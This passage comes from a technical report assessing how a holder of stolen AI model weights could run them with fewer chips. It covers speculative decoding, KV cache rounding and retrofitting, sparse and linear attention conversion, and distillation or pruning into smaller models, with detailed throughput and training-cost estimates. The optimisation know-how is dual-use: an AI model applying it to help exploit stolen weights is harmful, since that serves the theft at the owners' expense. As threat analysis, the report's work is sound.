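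Drafting takes time too. If one drafting step takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, then

speedup = tokens per check ÷ (1 + γc)

Chen and colleagues at DeepMind tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Their drafter had 4 billion parameters and took 1.8 milliseconds per token, against 14.1 for Chinchilla, so c was about 0.13. Four drafting steps add about half the time of a Chinchilla pass, which reduces the 3.4-fold gain to 2.2-fold. With four drafted tokens and one request at a time, they measured speedups of 1.9-fold to 2.5-fold, with the largest on programming.

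The drafter has to be small relative to the model it drafts for. Liu and colleagues put c at 12.5 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter drafter paired with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but at 37.5 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter paired with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. At α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the formula gives a 2.2-fold speedup for the Llama and only 1.3-fold for the Qwen. Longer drafts don't fix this, because a drafted token counts only if the software accepts every token before it. For the Llama, drafting eight tokens would yield 4.3 tokens per check, but the extra drafting time would cancel the gain.

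### Where the drafter comes from

Newer drafters reduce c by reusing work the large model has already done. EAGLE-3 adds a small network that takes the large model's internal representations of the text as input. According to *EAGLE-3* (2025), the method averages 5.9 tokens per check on Llama 3.3 70B and generates answers 4.1 times as fast.

DeepSeek-V3 comes with its own drafter, an extra module trained alongside the main model to predict one token further ahead. This method is called multi-token prediction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the main model accepts the drafted token 85 to 90 per cent of the time, so each check yields 1.85 to 1.9 tokens on average. The measured speedup was 1.8-fold, so drafting and checking added very little time. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that have adopted DeepSeek's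 design. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an improved version that trains three drafting layers with shared weights. On the GLM-5 developers' private prompts, this version produced 2.76 tokens per check, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

*DFlash* (2026) replaces step-by-step drafting with a small diffusion model that fills in a whole block of blank positions at once. *DScale* (2026) reports that this drafter proposes 15 tokens in a single pass. With Qwen3-8B on an A100 handling 16 requests, drafting took 11 per cent of the chip's working time and checking took 83 per cent. Faster drafting can therefore save little more time unless the large model also accepts a larger share of the drafted tokens.

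A thief needs a drafter that matches the stolen model. If the developer trained one with the model, the thief may get it along with the weights, but a partial copy of the drafter is less useful. The published weights of GLM-4.5-Air include only the first of its drafting modules, so users have to reuse that module for later tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate fell from 92 per cent for the first drafted token to 68 per cent for the second and 38 per cent for the third.

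If the holder doesn't have the developer's drafter, it would probably have to train one. It can't simply use a small published model, because the accept-or-reject rule compares the two models' probabilities over the same vocabulary of tokens. An EAGLE drafter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 0.25 billion parameters, 3 per cent of the main model's size, and the holder can generate training text with the stolen model.

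That text should match the holder's own work. EAGLE-3 drafters often save time by predicting only about 32,000 common tokens. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this leaves out about 22 per cent of the tokens in its multilingual test. With Llama 3.3 70B, EAGLE-3 produced 3.0 tokens per check on programming but only 1.7 on multilingual text. A Chinese holder of an American model could lose much of the speedup by using a drafter built for English.

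The simplest drafter needs no training. It looks for earlier text that matches the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed it. This works well for editing code, where the answer repeats much of the prompt, and badly for most other tasks.

### Why the gain disappears in a full batch

The speedup formula assumes that checking five positions takes as long as writing one token. This holds while memory reads limit the chip's speed, because the chip can use the same read of the weights for all five. But each position needs its own arithmetic, so once enough users share the chip to keep its arithmetic units busy, checking each rejected token takes time that the chip could have spent on another user's answer.

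The single H100 running Qwen-2.5 72B shows where this happens. The table uses α = 0.8 and γ = 4 and ignores caches and drafting time, which favours speculation:

| Batch | Tokens per second, plain | Tokens per second, speculative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 156 | 3.4-fold |
| 59 | 2,700 | 9,200 | 3.4-fold |
| 128 | 6,000 | 9,200 | 1.6-fold |
| 198 | 9,200 | 9,200 | None |
| 295 | 13,700 | 9,200 | Loses a third |

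With five positions per user, the chip reaches its arithmetic limit at 59 users instead of 295. From then on it checks 13,700 positions a second, but only 3.4 of every five become tokens. Speculative decoding therefore lets the chip use its full arithmetic capacity with fewer users, but lowers its maximum output.

### What happens in production software

Measured speedups shrink as a server handles more requests at once, though measurements differ on how steeply. Liu and colleagues at Berkeley ran their tests on H100s with vLLM, one of the free serving programs used for the results in the previous section. EAGLE, the predecessor of EAGLE-3, made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times as fast on school mathematics with one request at a time, and 1.21 times as fast with 128. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on four H100s, the speedup on ordinary chats fell from 1.96 times with one request to 1.72 times with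 32.

They also tested drafts that branch into several possible continuations. For a single request on Qwen3-8B, checking 21 branching tokens instead of three in a row raised the speedup from 1.65x to 1.85x. At a batch size of 64, the 21-token drafts made every workload slower than plain decoding, because the large model rejected about nine in ten drafted tokens.

*AgentSpec* (2026) reports a much sharper fall in speedup for a coding agent running on Qwen3-8B, also in vLLM. EAGLE-3 was over 2.5 times as fast as plain decoding at a batch size of one, but slower at batch sizes above 32. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found the opposite pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, which EAGLE sped up more at large batches than at small ones. The gain for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick fell as batches grew. The batch size at which speculation stops helping depends on the model, the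 drafter, the software and the length of the text, so an operator has to measure it.

Abramovich and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, tested current models on B200s with 32 requests at a time and three drafted tokens. Dividing the tokens per check by the speedup gives a rough idea of how much longer each round of drafting and checking took than a plain pass:

| Model | Drafter | Tokens per check | Speedup | Time per round, plain pass = 1 |
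|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | EAGLE-3 | 2.44 | 1.90 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | EAGLE-3 | 2.25 | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Multi-token prediction | 2.55 | 1.45 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | Multi-token prediction | 2.81 | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Copying earlier text | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.6 |

EAGLE-3 gave Llama 3.3 70B less than half of the 4.1-fold speedup that EAGLE-3's developers reported, although shorter drafts and more varied prompts explain part of the difference. Abramovich and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did better with three drafted tokens at small batch sizes and with one at large batch sizes. They also found that testing with random text, a common shortcut, overstated throughput by 23 per cent on average.

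### When a large batch still leaves arithmetic idle

Speculative decoding raises a chip's total output if the largest batch that fits in memory still leaves spare arithmetic capacity. This often happens with long conversations. The chip reads each conversation's cache once per pass, whether it checks one position or five, so when caches account for most of the reading, checking extra positions adds little time. *MagicDec* (2024) showed that for moderate to long texts, the speedup can grow with batch size. In one of its designs, the large model drafts for itself but reads only a small part of the cache while drafting.

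The drafter must also be accurate on long texts. Abramovich and colleagues found that two public EAGLE-3 drafters for gpt-oss-120b became much less accurate on long prompts. Drafters they trained themselves lost accuracy quickly once a prompt was longer than the training texts, but adjusting how the drafter encodes positions recovered much of it.

Long texts make speculative decoding less useful for DeepSeek-V3 than for most models, because its compressed cache reduces memory reading but requires more arithmetic. In the earlier example, sixteen H100s hold 870 conversations of 10,000 tokens and take 24 milliseconds to read their memory. At the chips' full advertised speed, the arithmetic takes about 6.4 milliseconds for each position checked in every conversation. Checking two positions per conversation therefore takes well under the reading time, but checking four would exceed it. With the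 model's own drafter and its 1.8-fold speedup, output would rise from about 2,300 to 4,100 tokens a second per chip. That is close to the network's limit, because the chips have to exchange data for rejected tokens as well as accepted ones.

This saves chips because each conversation would advance at about 76 tokens a second, finish sooner and free its memory for the next one. But Huawei's 1,943 tokens a second and one of the SGLang results on H100s already include the speedup from a drafter, so a holder can't multiply those figures by 1.8.

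**Mixtures of experts.** A sparse model needs a very large batch to use a chip's full arithmetic capacity, which leaves more capacity for checking drafted tokens. But each drafted token may require the chip to read additional experts. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that seven drafted tokens roughly tripled the expert-layer overhead in Mixtral, an older sparse model with eight large experts per layer.

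*MoESD* (2025) therefore predicted that speculation would help sparse models little at small batches and most at moderate ones, where the chips read nearly all the experts anyway. If DeepSeek-V3's router chose experts evenly and independently, 32 requests would use 163 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, and checking four positions for each request would use 252. Reading the extra experts may explain much of the extra time per round that NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-R1. At 128 requests, the model would already use 252 experts, so checking more positions would add almost no reading. With one drafted token per request, arithmetic would become the limit only at about 4,700 requests.

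Recent models do better at small batches than this theory predicts. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) tested ten sparse models with three drafted tokens. Several of the models with many small experts gained most at or near a batch size of one. One reason is that neighbouring tokens often use the same experts. In Qwen3-30B, four consecutive tokens used 2.4 times as many experts as one token, compared with 3.6 times if experts were chosen at random. Small experts also take up less of the chip's time than their size suggests. For Qwen3-235B on H100s, checking four positions took only about 12 per cent longer than writing one token, whereas an estimate based on the weights alone implied it would take almost twice as long.

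The theory still describes models with a few large experts, including Mixtral, which gained most from speculation at moderate batch sizes. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes that published measurements disagree on whether speculation speeds up sparse models at all. The results from Ranjan and colleagues are encouraging for someone running a stolen sparse model on a few chips, but they are less informative about a national service, which would use far larger batches.

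Chips may also sit idle when a holder trains the stolen model further with reinforcement learning. Each round starts with the model writing a large set of answers. Short answers finish first, leaving the chips underused while a few very long ones finish. *Beat the long tail* (2025) describes a typical run in which the number of answers still being written dropped sharply after about 100 tokens. Speculative decoding can use the spare computing capacity to finish the long answers sooner, and because it preserves the model's probabilities, it doesn't distort the training.

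*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) claims that its system made training 1.4 to 2.3 times as efficient as the best alternatives. But *BubbleSpec* (2026) argues that drafting models lose their advantage at the large batches that start each round, and proposes using the idle chips to prepare drafts for later rounds. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes that speculation speeds up only the writing. If writing takes 60 per cent of a training round, making it twice as fast shortens the round by 30 per cent. An ordinary service has fewer idle chips because it can start a new request whenever an old one finishes.

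### Total output or fast answers

To get the most output from scarce chips, a holder should first fill the batch, then draft tokens only if arithmetic capacity is still idle. Drafting one token might raise output by up to 80 per cent for a sparse model with long conversations. For a dense model with short conversations and enough memory for a full batch, it may be best to draft none. The operator can adjust the draft length as demand changes, so speculative decoding needn't reduce output during busy periods.

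Speculative decoding saves chips as well as time for a company that sells quick replies. In the Qwen example, plain decoding on one H100 can't give any user more than 47 tokens a second, however few people share the chip. With speculation, 59 users could each receive up to 156. Without a drafter, the company would have to spread the model over several chips to reach that speed. Someone running software agents at 20 tokens a second doesn't need the extra speed, because plain decoding can already deliver more than twice that rate.

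## Can a finished model be refitted with cheaper attention?

When texts are long, the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, accounts for most of the memory and memory-reading time needed to serve a model. Engineers can shrink the cache of a finished model, but the methods that shrink it most without making the answers worse usually require some further training.

### How much memory one long conversation takes

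A text of 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, is within the reach of a software agent working through a large set of files. The memory it needs is

cache per user = numbers stored per token × bytes per number × tokens kept

Most models since 2023 use grouped attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that grouping makes the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 8 times smaller than storing every head separately would make it, and that DeepSeek-V3's cache, which holds a compressed summary instead, is 57 times smaller. In Kimi-Linear, a small model from Moonshot AI, only 7 of the 27 attention layers have a cache that grows with the text, according to *KV-LTM* (2026).

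| Model | Cache per token | Cache at 128,000 tokens | Users per 80 GB chip, if caches had all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter Llama without grouping (hypothetical) | 2,621 KB | 336 GB | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, grouped | 516 KB | 66 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grouped | 328 KB | 42 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, compressed | 70 KB | 9.0 GB | 8 |
| Kimi-Linear, mostly without a growing cache | 8 KB | 1.0 GB, plus a fixed amount | up to 77 |

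Weights take up much of the memory in practice. The sixteen H100s in the earlier example have 609 gigabytes left after loading DeepSeek-V3, enough for 67 users with texts this long, or about four per chip. The same chips could hold 870 conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

Bigger batches don't help, because the chips have to read each user's cache separately. An H100 takes 2.7 milliseconds to read one 9-gigabyte cache, so it can generate at most 372 tokens a second at this length, enough for about 19 running copies. With Llama 3.3 70B's cache, the limit is 80 tokens a second, enough for four copies.

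A retrofit can reduce any of the three quantities in the formula. Rounding reduces the bytes per number, discarding tokens reduces how many are kept, and a new attention design reduces how many numbers are stored per token. Engineers can also keep the whole cache in memory and read only part of it, which saves time but doesn't free memory for more users.

### Rounding and discarding without training

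Keys are hard to round accurately because a few positions in each key hold much larger numbers than the rest. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes how KIVI, a 2-bit method, handles this by giving each position within the key its own scale. KIVI scales values token by token and keeps the most recent tokens at full precision.

*TurboQuant* (2025) takes a different approach that needs no sample text. *PolyKV* (2026) sets out the steps of its 3-bit version:

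1. The software multiplies each key or value by a fixed random rotation, which mixes all its numbers together. This spreads the outliers out, so the results follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the text.
2. Because the curve is known in advance, one list of eight values works for everything: 0.245, 0.756, 1.344 and 2.152, each with a plus or minus sign and scaled to the width of the curve.
3. The software stores a 3-bit code for the nearest value. When the model needs the key or value again, the software looks up the code and reverses the rotation.

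The squared error is about 3 per cent of the original's squared length, but a small average error doesn't guarantee good answers. Wang, Xie and Ji (2026), in *MLAfication*, tested two other rounding methods on the cache of Qwen3-30B, a sparse model with 30 billion parameters. They used LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents:

| Cache precision | Memory saved | Score, better method | Score, worse method |
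|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 4 bits | 72% | 31.8 | 31.5 |
| 2 bits | 84% | 29.0 | 10.9 |

Either method lowers the score by about a point at 4 bits, but at 2 bits one method weakens the model and the other makes it useless.

Discarding tokens is riskier. A method called H2O drops the tokens that have received the least attention so far, and TOVA drops those that receive the least at the current step. Both assume that a token the model isn't using now won't matter later. A common test of this is to hide one fact in a long text and ask the model for it at the end. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B found the fact 96 per cent of the time with its full cache. With a quarter of the cache, it succeeded 13 per cent of the time with H2O and 28 per cent with TOVA. Its score on school mathematics,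 which takes several steps of reasoning, fell from 47 to 15 with H2O and 20 with TOVA. However, the model was very small, and the test kept fewer recent tokens than H2O and TOVA were designed for. Singh reports that SnapKV, a more selective method, nearly matches full-cache scores on broad long-text benchmarks while keeping about a quarter of the tokens. But he warns that discarding fails abruptly when an answer could depend on any part of the text.

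That is a serious problem for software agents, which may need a file name or an error message they saw 50,000 tokens earlier. Agent software often uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a job with a short summary. Compaction has the same weakness, because the model can't recover a detail that the summary leaves out.

Quest avoids this by keeping the whole cache and reading only the blocks that seem relevant to the current token. In the same test, it found the hidden fact 96 per cent of the time while reading a quarter of the cache. But it needs slightly more memory than before because it also stores a description of each block.

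Better memory management reduces memory use without losing anything, but current serving programs already include it. Singh notes that older software wasted 60 to 80 per cent of cache memory, mostly by reserving space that requests never used. Allocating memory in small blocks brought the waste below 4 per cent.

### Training a model to choose what to drop

Łańcucki and colleagues found that a short round of training makes discarding keys and values much safer. Their method, dynamic memory sparsification, adds a prediction of whether the model can do without each token's key and value in each key-value head. If the prediction is yes, the software waits another 256 tokens before discarding them. During the delay, newer tokens can still draw on the marked token, so useful information can pass into their own keys and values. When the researchers removed the delay, scores collapsed.

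A yes-or-no choice is hard to train because a small adjustment to the weights usually leaves it unchanged. During training, the researchers replaced it with a number between 0 and 1 that partly hides the token. They trained the model to reproduce the original model's probabilities and penalised it for dropping fewer tokens than the target. They raised the target gradually, shrinking the cache to a quarter of its original size within 300 training steps and to an eighth within 700. An older method that merged tokens instead of dropping them needed 44,000 steps to reach an eighth.

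The largest model they refitted was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Across their three Qwen models, fourfold compression mostly preserved scores on mathematics, science and programming, while eightfold compression lowered them by about 3.5 points on average. At fourfold compression, the 1-billion-parameter Llama still found the hidden fact 97 per cent of the time, but its score on a broad exam of factual knowledge fell from 48 to 40. They estimated speed from the number of cache entries read, so a real service might speed up less than the compression suggests.

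### Converting to a compressed cache

Engineers can also give a model with grouped attention a compressed cache like DeepSeek's. A standard layer multiplies a token's representation by one table of weights to get its keys and by another to get its values. The conversion joins these two tables and approximates the result as the product of two thinner ones. The first thin table produces a short list of numbers, and only this list is cached. The second can expand the list back into keys and values, but the software can avoid that step by merging the second table into neighbouring calculations and using the short list directly.

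But most models record a token's position by rotating the numbers in its key by an angle that differs for every position, so the software can't combine the second table with anything in advance. The conversion therefore keeps position in only 64 of the key's numbers, which disrupts a model that learned to use position in all of them.

The damage from converting a model without retraining is easy to miss in short tests. When Wang and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-7B this way, cutting its cache by 44 per cent, its average on short questions fell only from 63 to 60, but its score on long documents fell from 29 to 7.

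Retraining repairs most of this. Wang and colleagues retrained the converted Qwen3-30B to reproduce the original's probabilities, adjusting only the attention tables and leaving the experts and router alone. They measured speed on one H200 with 256 requests at a time, each with a prompt and an answer of about 16,000 tokens:

| Memory saved | Training tokens | LongBench score | Output compared with the original |
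|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.7 | 1 |
| 44% | 0.3 billion | 31.4 | 1.5-fold |
| 69% | 1.2 billion | 29.5 | 2.4-fold |
| 81% | 2 billion | 28.0 | 3.0-fold |

Storing the smallest cache in 8 bits raised the gain to 5.35-fold.

As a control, the researchers trained an unconverted Qwen3-30B on the same text as the 69 per cent version. It scored only 0.13 points higher than the converted model, so about 3.0 of the 3.1 points lost came from further training on text less suitable than Alibaba's own. A thief without the developer's data would face the same problem.

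Plain rounding is also the better place to start for this model. Storing the original cache in 4 bits saves 72 per cent of the memory and lowers the score by about one point, while the conversion saves 69 per cent, lowers the score by three points and needs training. Conversion becomes worthwhile when someone wants a smaller cache than rounding alone can safely provide. Combining that conversion with 4-bit rounding saves 91 per cent of the memory and scores 28.9, about the same score as 2-bit rounding alone, which saves 84 per cent.

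*TransMLA* (Meng, 2025) reports that cutting the cache of Llama 2 7B, an older model that stores keys and values for every head, by 93 per cent made it ten times as fast with 8,000 tokens of text. But when Wang and colleagues tried the same conversion without retraining, the model's LongBench score fell from 27 to less than 1. According to Meng, restoring comparable performance takes 6 billion tokens of training.

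Small differences in design can stop a conversion from working. Qwen3 and many other recent models rescale each key to a standard size. TransMLA can't handle this, and neither could MHA2MLA, the earlier method that Wang and colleagues extended. When they deleted the rescaling from Qwen3-30B, its LongBench score fell to 22 at the mildest compression. Replacing the rescaling with a fixed average kept the score at 31. Someone adapting an unfamiliar stolen model would need to find and solve problems like this without the developer's help.

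### DeepSeek's sparse attention

DeepSeek refitted its own full-size model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes adding sparse attention to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a later version of the reference model. Before each attention step, a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token:

score of an earlier token = sum over indexer heads of [head's weight × max(0, query · key)]

The query represents the information sought for the current token, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or about one in 62 in a text of 128,000. The indexer still has to score every token, but it needs relatively little computation because it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

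DeepSeek first froze everything except the indexer and trained it on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention would weight most. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, using the same mix of long texts it had used to prepare the earlier version for 128,000-token inputs. Finally, it repeated post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

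People comparing answers from the original model and the refitted sparse version in a public arena rated them about equally. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher. These results are the strongest evidence that a retrofit can work at frontier scale, though the developer did it with its own data and training methods.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a significant speedup on long texts, estimated from the company's H800 service. The gain depends on how much of the data read from memory in each pass was cache. On the sixteen H100s with 67 long conversations, reading only the selected tokens would make each pass at most 1.9 times as fast, because the chips still have to read the weights. In the 72-chip arrangement described earlier, where caches can fill 58 of each chip's 80 gigabytes, the limit is about 3.5 times. Both figures ignore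 the data the indexer has to read. The chips can't hold more conversations than before, because a later token might need any earlier one, so the whole cache has to stay in memory.

Engineers can trim the indexer too. In *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no clear loss on three long-text benchmarks with its indexer cut to one-eighth, even without retraining. With the indexer cut to one thirty-second, the model lost 30 points on the hardest of the three, LongBench v2, and retraining reduced the loss to 5 points.

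### Doing without a growing cache

Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size table in each layer, which the model updates after every token. The table takes up the same memory after 128,000 tokens as after 1,000. Converting a model to linear attention can take far less training than converting it to sparse attention, even though the change seems more drastic. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters using 350 to 700 million tokens. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000.

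Goldstein and colleagues say the converted models' quality stays close to the originals'. They claim record benchmark scores only among linear-attention models of the same size. A fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a text that keeps getting longer, so the converted models are most likely to struggle with retrieving exact facts from long documents. Kimi-Linear's seven layers with a growing cache are one way to limit this problem.

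### What a holder short of chips could use

| Method | Largest model in these tests | Further training | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit cache rounding | 30 billion parameters | None | Memory and reading |
| Discarding with H2O or TOVA | 1 billion | None | Memory and reading |
| Dynamic memory sparsification | 32 billion | 300 to 700 steps | Memory and reading |
| Conversion to a compressed cache | 30 billion | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens | Memory and reading |
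| Conversion to linear attention | 72 billion | 0.35 to 0.7 billion tokens | Memory and reading |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | 671 billion | 946 billion tokens, then post-training | Reading and arithmetic |

Chips are a smaller obstacle than the training figures suggest. At the 250 billion operations per training token that Zhao and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, 946 billion tokens take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If each chip sustains a fifth of the H100's 8-bit speed, this is about 166,000 chip-hours, or about three and a half days on 2,048 chips, the number of H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. The real figure could be several times higher, because Zhao and colleagues assumed texts of 4,096 tokens and DeepSeek used texts of 128,000. Even then, a holder with 100,000 chips could do the retraining in a few weeks with 2 per cent of its fleet. Repeating the post-training would take more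 computing. DeepSeek says its budget for that stage was over a tenth of its pre-training budget.

The holder would have more trouble finding suitable data and preserving what the model learned in post-training. It can generate training text with the stolen model and train the refitted version to match the original's probabilities, which someone who can see only the model's answers usually can't do. Wang and colleagues found that matching the probabilities gave better LongBench scores than ordinary next-word training in all 12 comparisons, by as much as 5 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen.

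But Wang and colleagues converted only base models, which had not yet gone through post-training, so we can't tell from their results whether conversion damages a model's ability to follow instructions or use tools. Łańcucki and colleagues did test reasoning models, but neither group tested agents. DeepSeek avoided the problem by starting from a base version and redoing the post-training after conversion. A thief might have only the finished model, without the base version or a record of how the developer trained it.

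The holder also has less to gain if the stolen model already has a compact cache. Wang and colleagues list Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and the GLM-5 series among the models that use DeepSeek's compressed design. Converting these to a compressed cache would achieve nothing, and dropping tokens head by head would probably work poorly because all the heads share the same stored summary. Rounding may also do more damage to compact caches. With the better 2-bit method, the original Qwen3-30B lost 3.7 points on LongBench, while the converted versions lost 4.7 to 6.3 points on top of what they had already lost in conversion.

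The obvious step for DeepSeek-V3 is to store the cache in 8 bits instead of 16. With 128,000-token texts, the sixteen H100s could then serve 135 users at once instead of 67, and output would double from about 175 to 350 tokens a second per chip. Going down to 4 bits would make room for 270 users, but it wouldn't double output again. If attention ran at two-thirds of advertised speed, as it did in the tests mentioned earlier, the arithmetic would take about 27 milliseconds per pass, longer than the 24 milliseconds the chips need to read their memory. To get past that limit, the holder would need a change such as sparse attention, which also reduces the arithmetic.

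## Can the model be replaced by a smaller one trained from it?

All the methods so far keep the stolen model and run it more cheaply. Its holder can also distil it, using it as a "teacher" to train a smaller "student" model. The student may need far fewer chips, but it usually lacks some of the teacher's abilities. Distillation helps explain why the price of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling.

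### How a student learns from its teacher

Ordinary training adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token came next in a text. Someone with the teacher's weights can also see what probability the teacher gave to every other token. After "The meeting is on", the text may continue with "Monday", while the teacher gives Monday 60 per cent, Tuesday 25 and Friday 15. The student can then learn from one example that the other two days would also make sense. Engineers train it to minimise

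loss for one token = −(sum over all tokens of [teacher's probability × log(student's probability)])

which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The student can also train on text the teacher has written, including its step-by-step reasoning. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that this has the same objective, because text sampled from the teacher reflects its probabilities. But each sample shows only one token per position, so the student learns less from the same amount of text.

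A student trained on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would have avoided, it has to continue from a situation it never saw in training, and the errors build up over a long answer. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score every token:

penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

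The penalty is about 3.9 if the student gave a token a 50 per cent chance and the teacher gave it 1 per cent, and zero if they agree. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Reinforcement learning would show only that the answer was wrong. Scoring also takes little compute, because the teacher can process all the tokens in the answer in parallel, as it does with a prompt.

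The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained six smaller models on teachers' answers and then with on-policy distillation. For a student with 8 billion parameters, its researchers compared this second stage with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. AIME is an American mathematics competition:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
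| Teacher's answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Alibaba also claims that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let the student solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the reported gain amounts to one extra problem per exam.

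Thinking Machines Lab found a similar saving. Raising an 8-billion-parameter student from 60 to 70 per cent on AIME 2024 took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including the teacher's share. One H100 running at a fifth of its 8-bit speed could do that in about five days. Extrapolating from a smaller run, the company estimates that training on more teacher-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the answers already existed. The teacher in the experiment also had 8 billion parameters, although the company counted its computing as if it had 32 billion. The result therefore shows how little computing it can take to transfer a skill between models, but not how much of a large model's ability fits into a small one.

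On-policy distillation can also make a model's reasoning shorter without making the model smaller. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a more concise style from a teacher of the same design, with no loss of performance. The experiment used one server with eight B200s.

### When a student repays its training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a student's error depends on its size, how much text it trains on and how accurate the teacher is. The teacher's size matters only because it affects the teacher's accuracy.

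Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Even then, ordinary training did at least as well once the student had enough text and computing. Distillation therefore lets a small model reach a given level of ability with less computing, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model of that size can learn. Busbridge and colleagues also measured a "capacity gap", in which a better teacher eventually produced a worse student because the student could no longer imitate it. Someone who holds a stolen model and wants a very small one might do better with a weaker teacher.

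A thief gets the teacher without paying to train it. The remaining cost is roughly

operations per training token = 6 × student's active parameters + 2 × teacher's active parameters

For each training token, the teacher and student both use two operations per parameter to process the token, and the student uses four more per parameter to adjust its weights. Suppose the teacher is DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, and the student has a fifth as many, 7.4 billion. Each training token then takes 74 billion operations for the teacher and 44 billion for the student, or 118 billion in total. Each token the student later serves in place of the teacher takes 15 billion operations instead of 74 billion, saving 59 billion. The student has therefore saved as many operations as its training used once it has served two tokens for every token it trained on. If the student also has to write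 the training text, it must serve 2.25 tokens for every training token.

| Training tokens | Tokens to serve before it pays | Training time on 100,000 H100s | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 5 minutes | 22 days |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 50 minutes | 7 months |
| 36 trillion, as in Qwen3's pre-training | 72 trillion | 30 hours | 21 years |

These times assume that each chip sustains a fifth of its 8-bit speed, which would be hard to achieve with 100,000 chips on a single run. Even at a lower speed, training would be a small burden for a holder with that many chips. If each chip generated 1,072 tokens a second, the average across DeepSeek's whole service, they would produce 2 trillion tokens in about five hours and 72 trillion in eight days. A group with sixteen chips would have enough computing power for only a short round of retraining.

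A student that needs a fifth of the teacher's arithmetic may still need more than a fifth of the chips. Suppose it also has a fifth of the teacher's total parameters but stores as much in its cache for each token. On sixteen H100s, its weights take up 134 gigabytes instead of 671, which leaves room for 1.9 times as many conversations of 10,000 tokens. If memory is the limit, output rises 1.9-fold. A student with fewer layers would have smaller caches and gain more. Even with a 1.9-fold gain, the student saves as much chip time as its training used after serving about 1.5 tokens per training token, because training makes better use of a chip's arithmetic than serving does.

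### Cutting down the original

Engineers can make a student by pruning the teacher, which means removing parts of it, and then training what remains to match the original. This takes less training than starting from scratch. The student also keeps the teacher's token vocabulary, so the two models' probabilities are easy to compare. NVIDIA built its Minitron models this way. Busbridge and colleagues list Minitron among the model families in which distillation beat ordinary training, but they also cite a study that found the opposite.

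NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (2024) tailors the cuts to a particular chip. Engineers train less demanding substitutes for each part of the model to imitate the original, and an optimisation program then picks the combination that best fits the memory and speed limits. NVIDIA used this to turn 70-billion-parameter Llamas into models of 51 and 49 billion parameters that each run on a single H100. After a short round of further training, the 49-billion-parameter model could still handle 128,000 tokens, like the original. These cuts remove less than a third of the parameters, far less than the four-fifths in the break-even example.

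For a mixture of experts, the obvious parts to remove are the least useful experts. The method in *REAP the Experts* (2025) runs sample text through the model and scores each expert:

expert's score = average over the tokens it processed of [router's weight × size of the expert's output]

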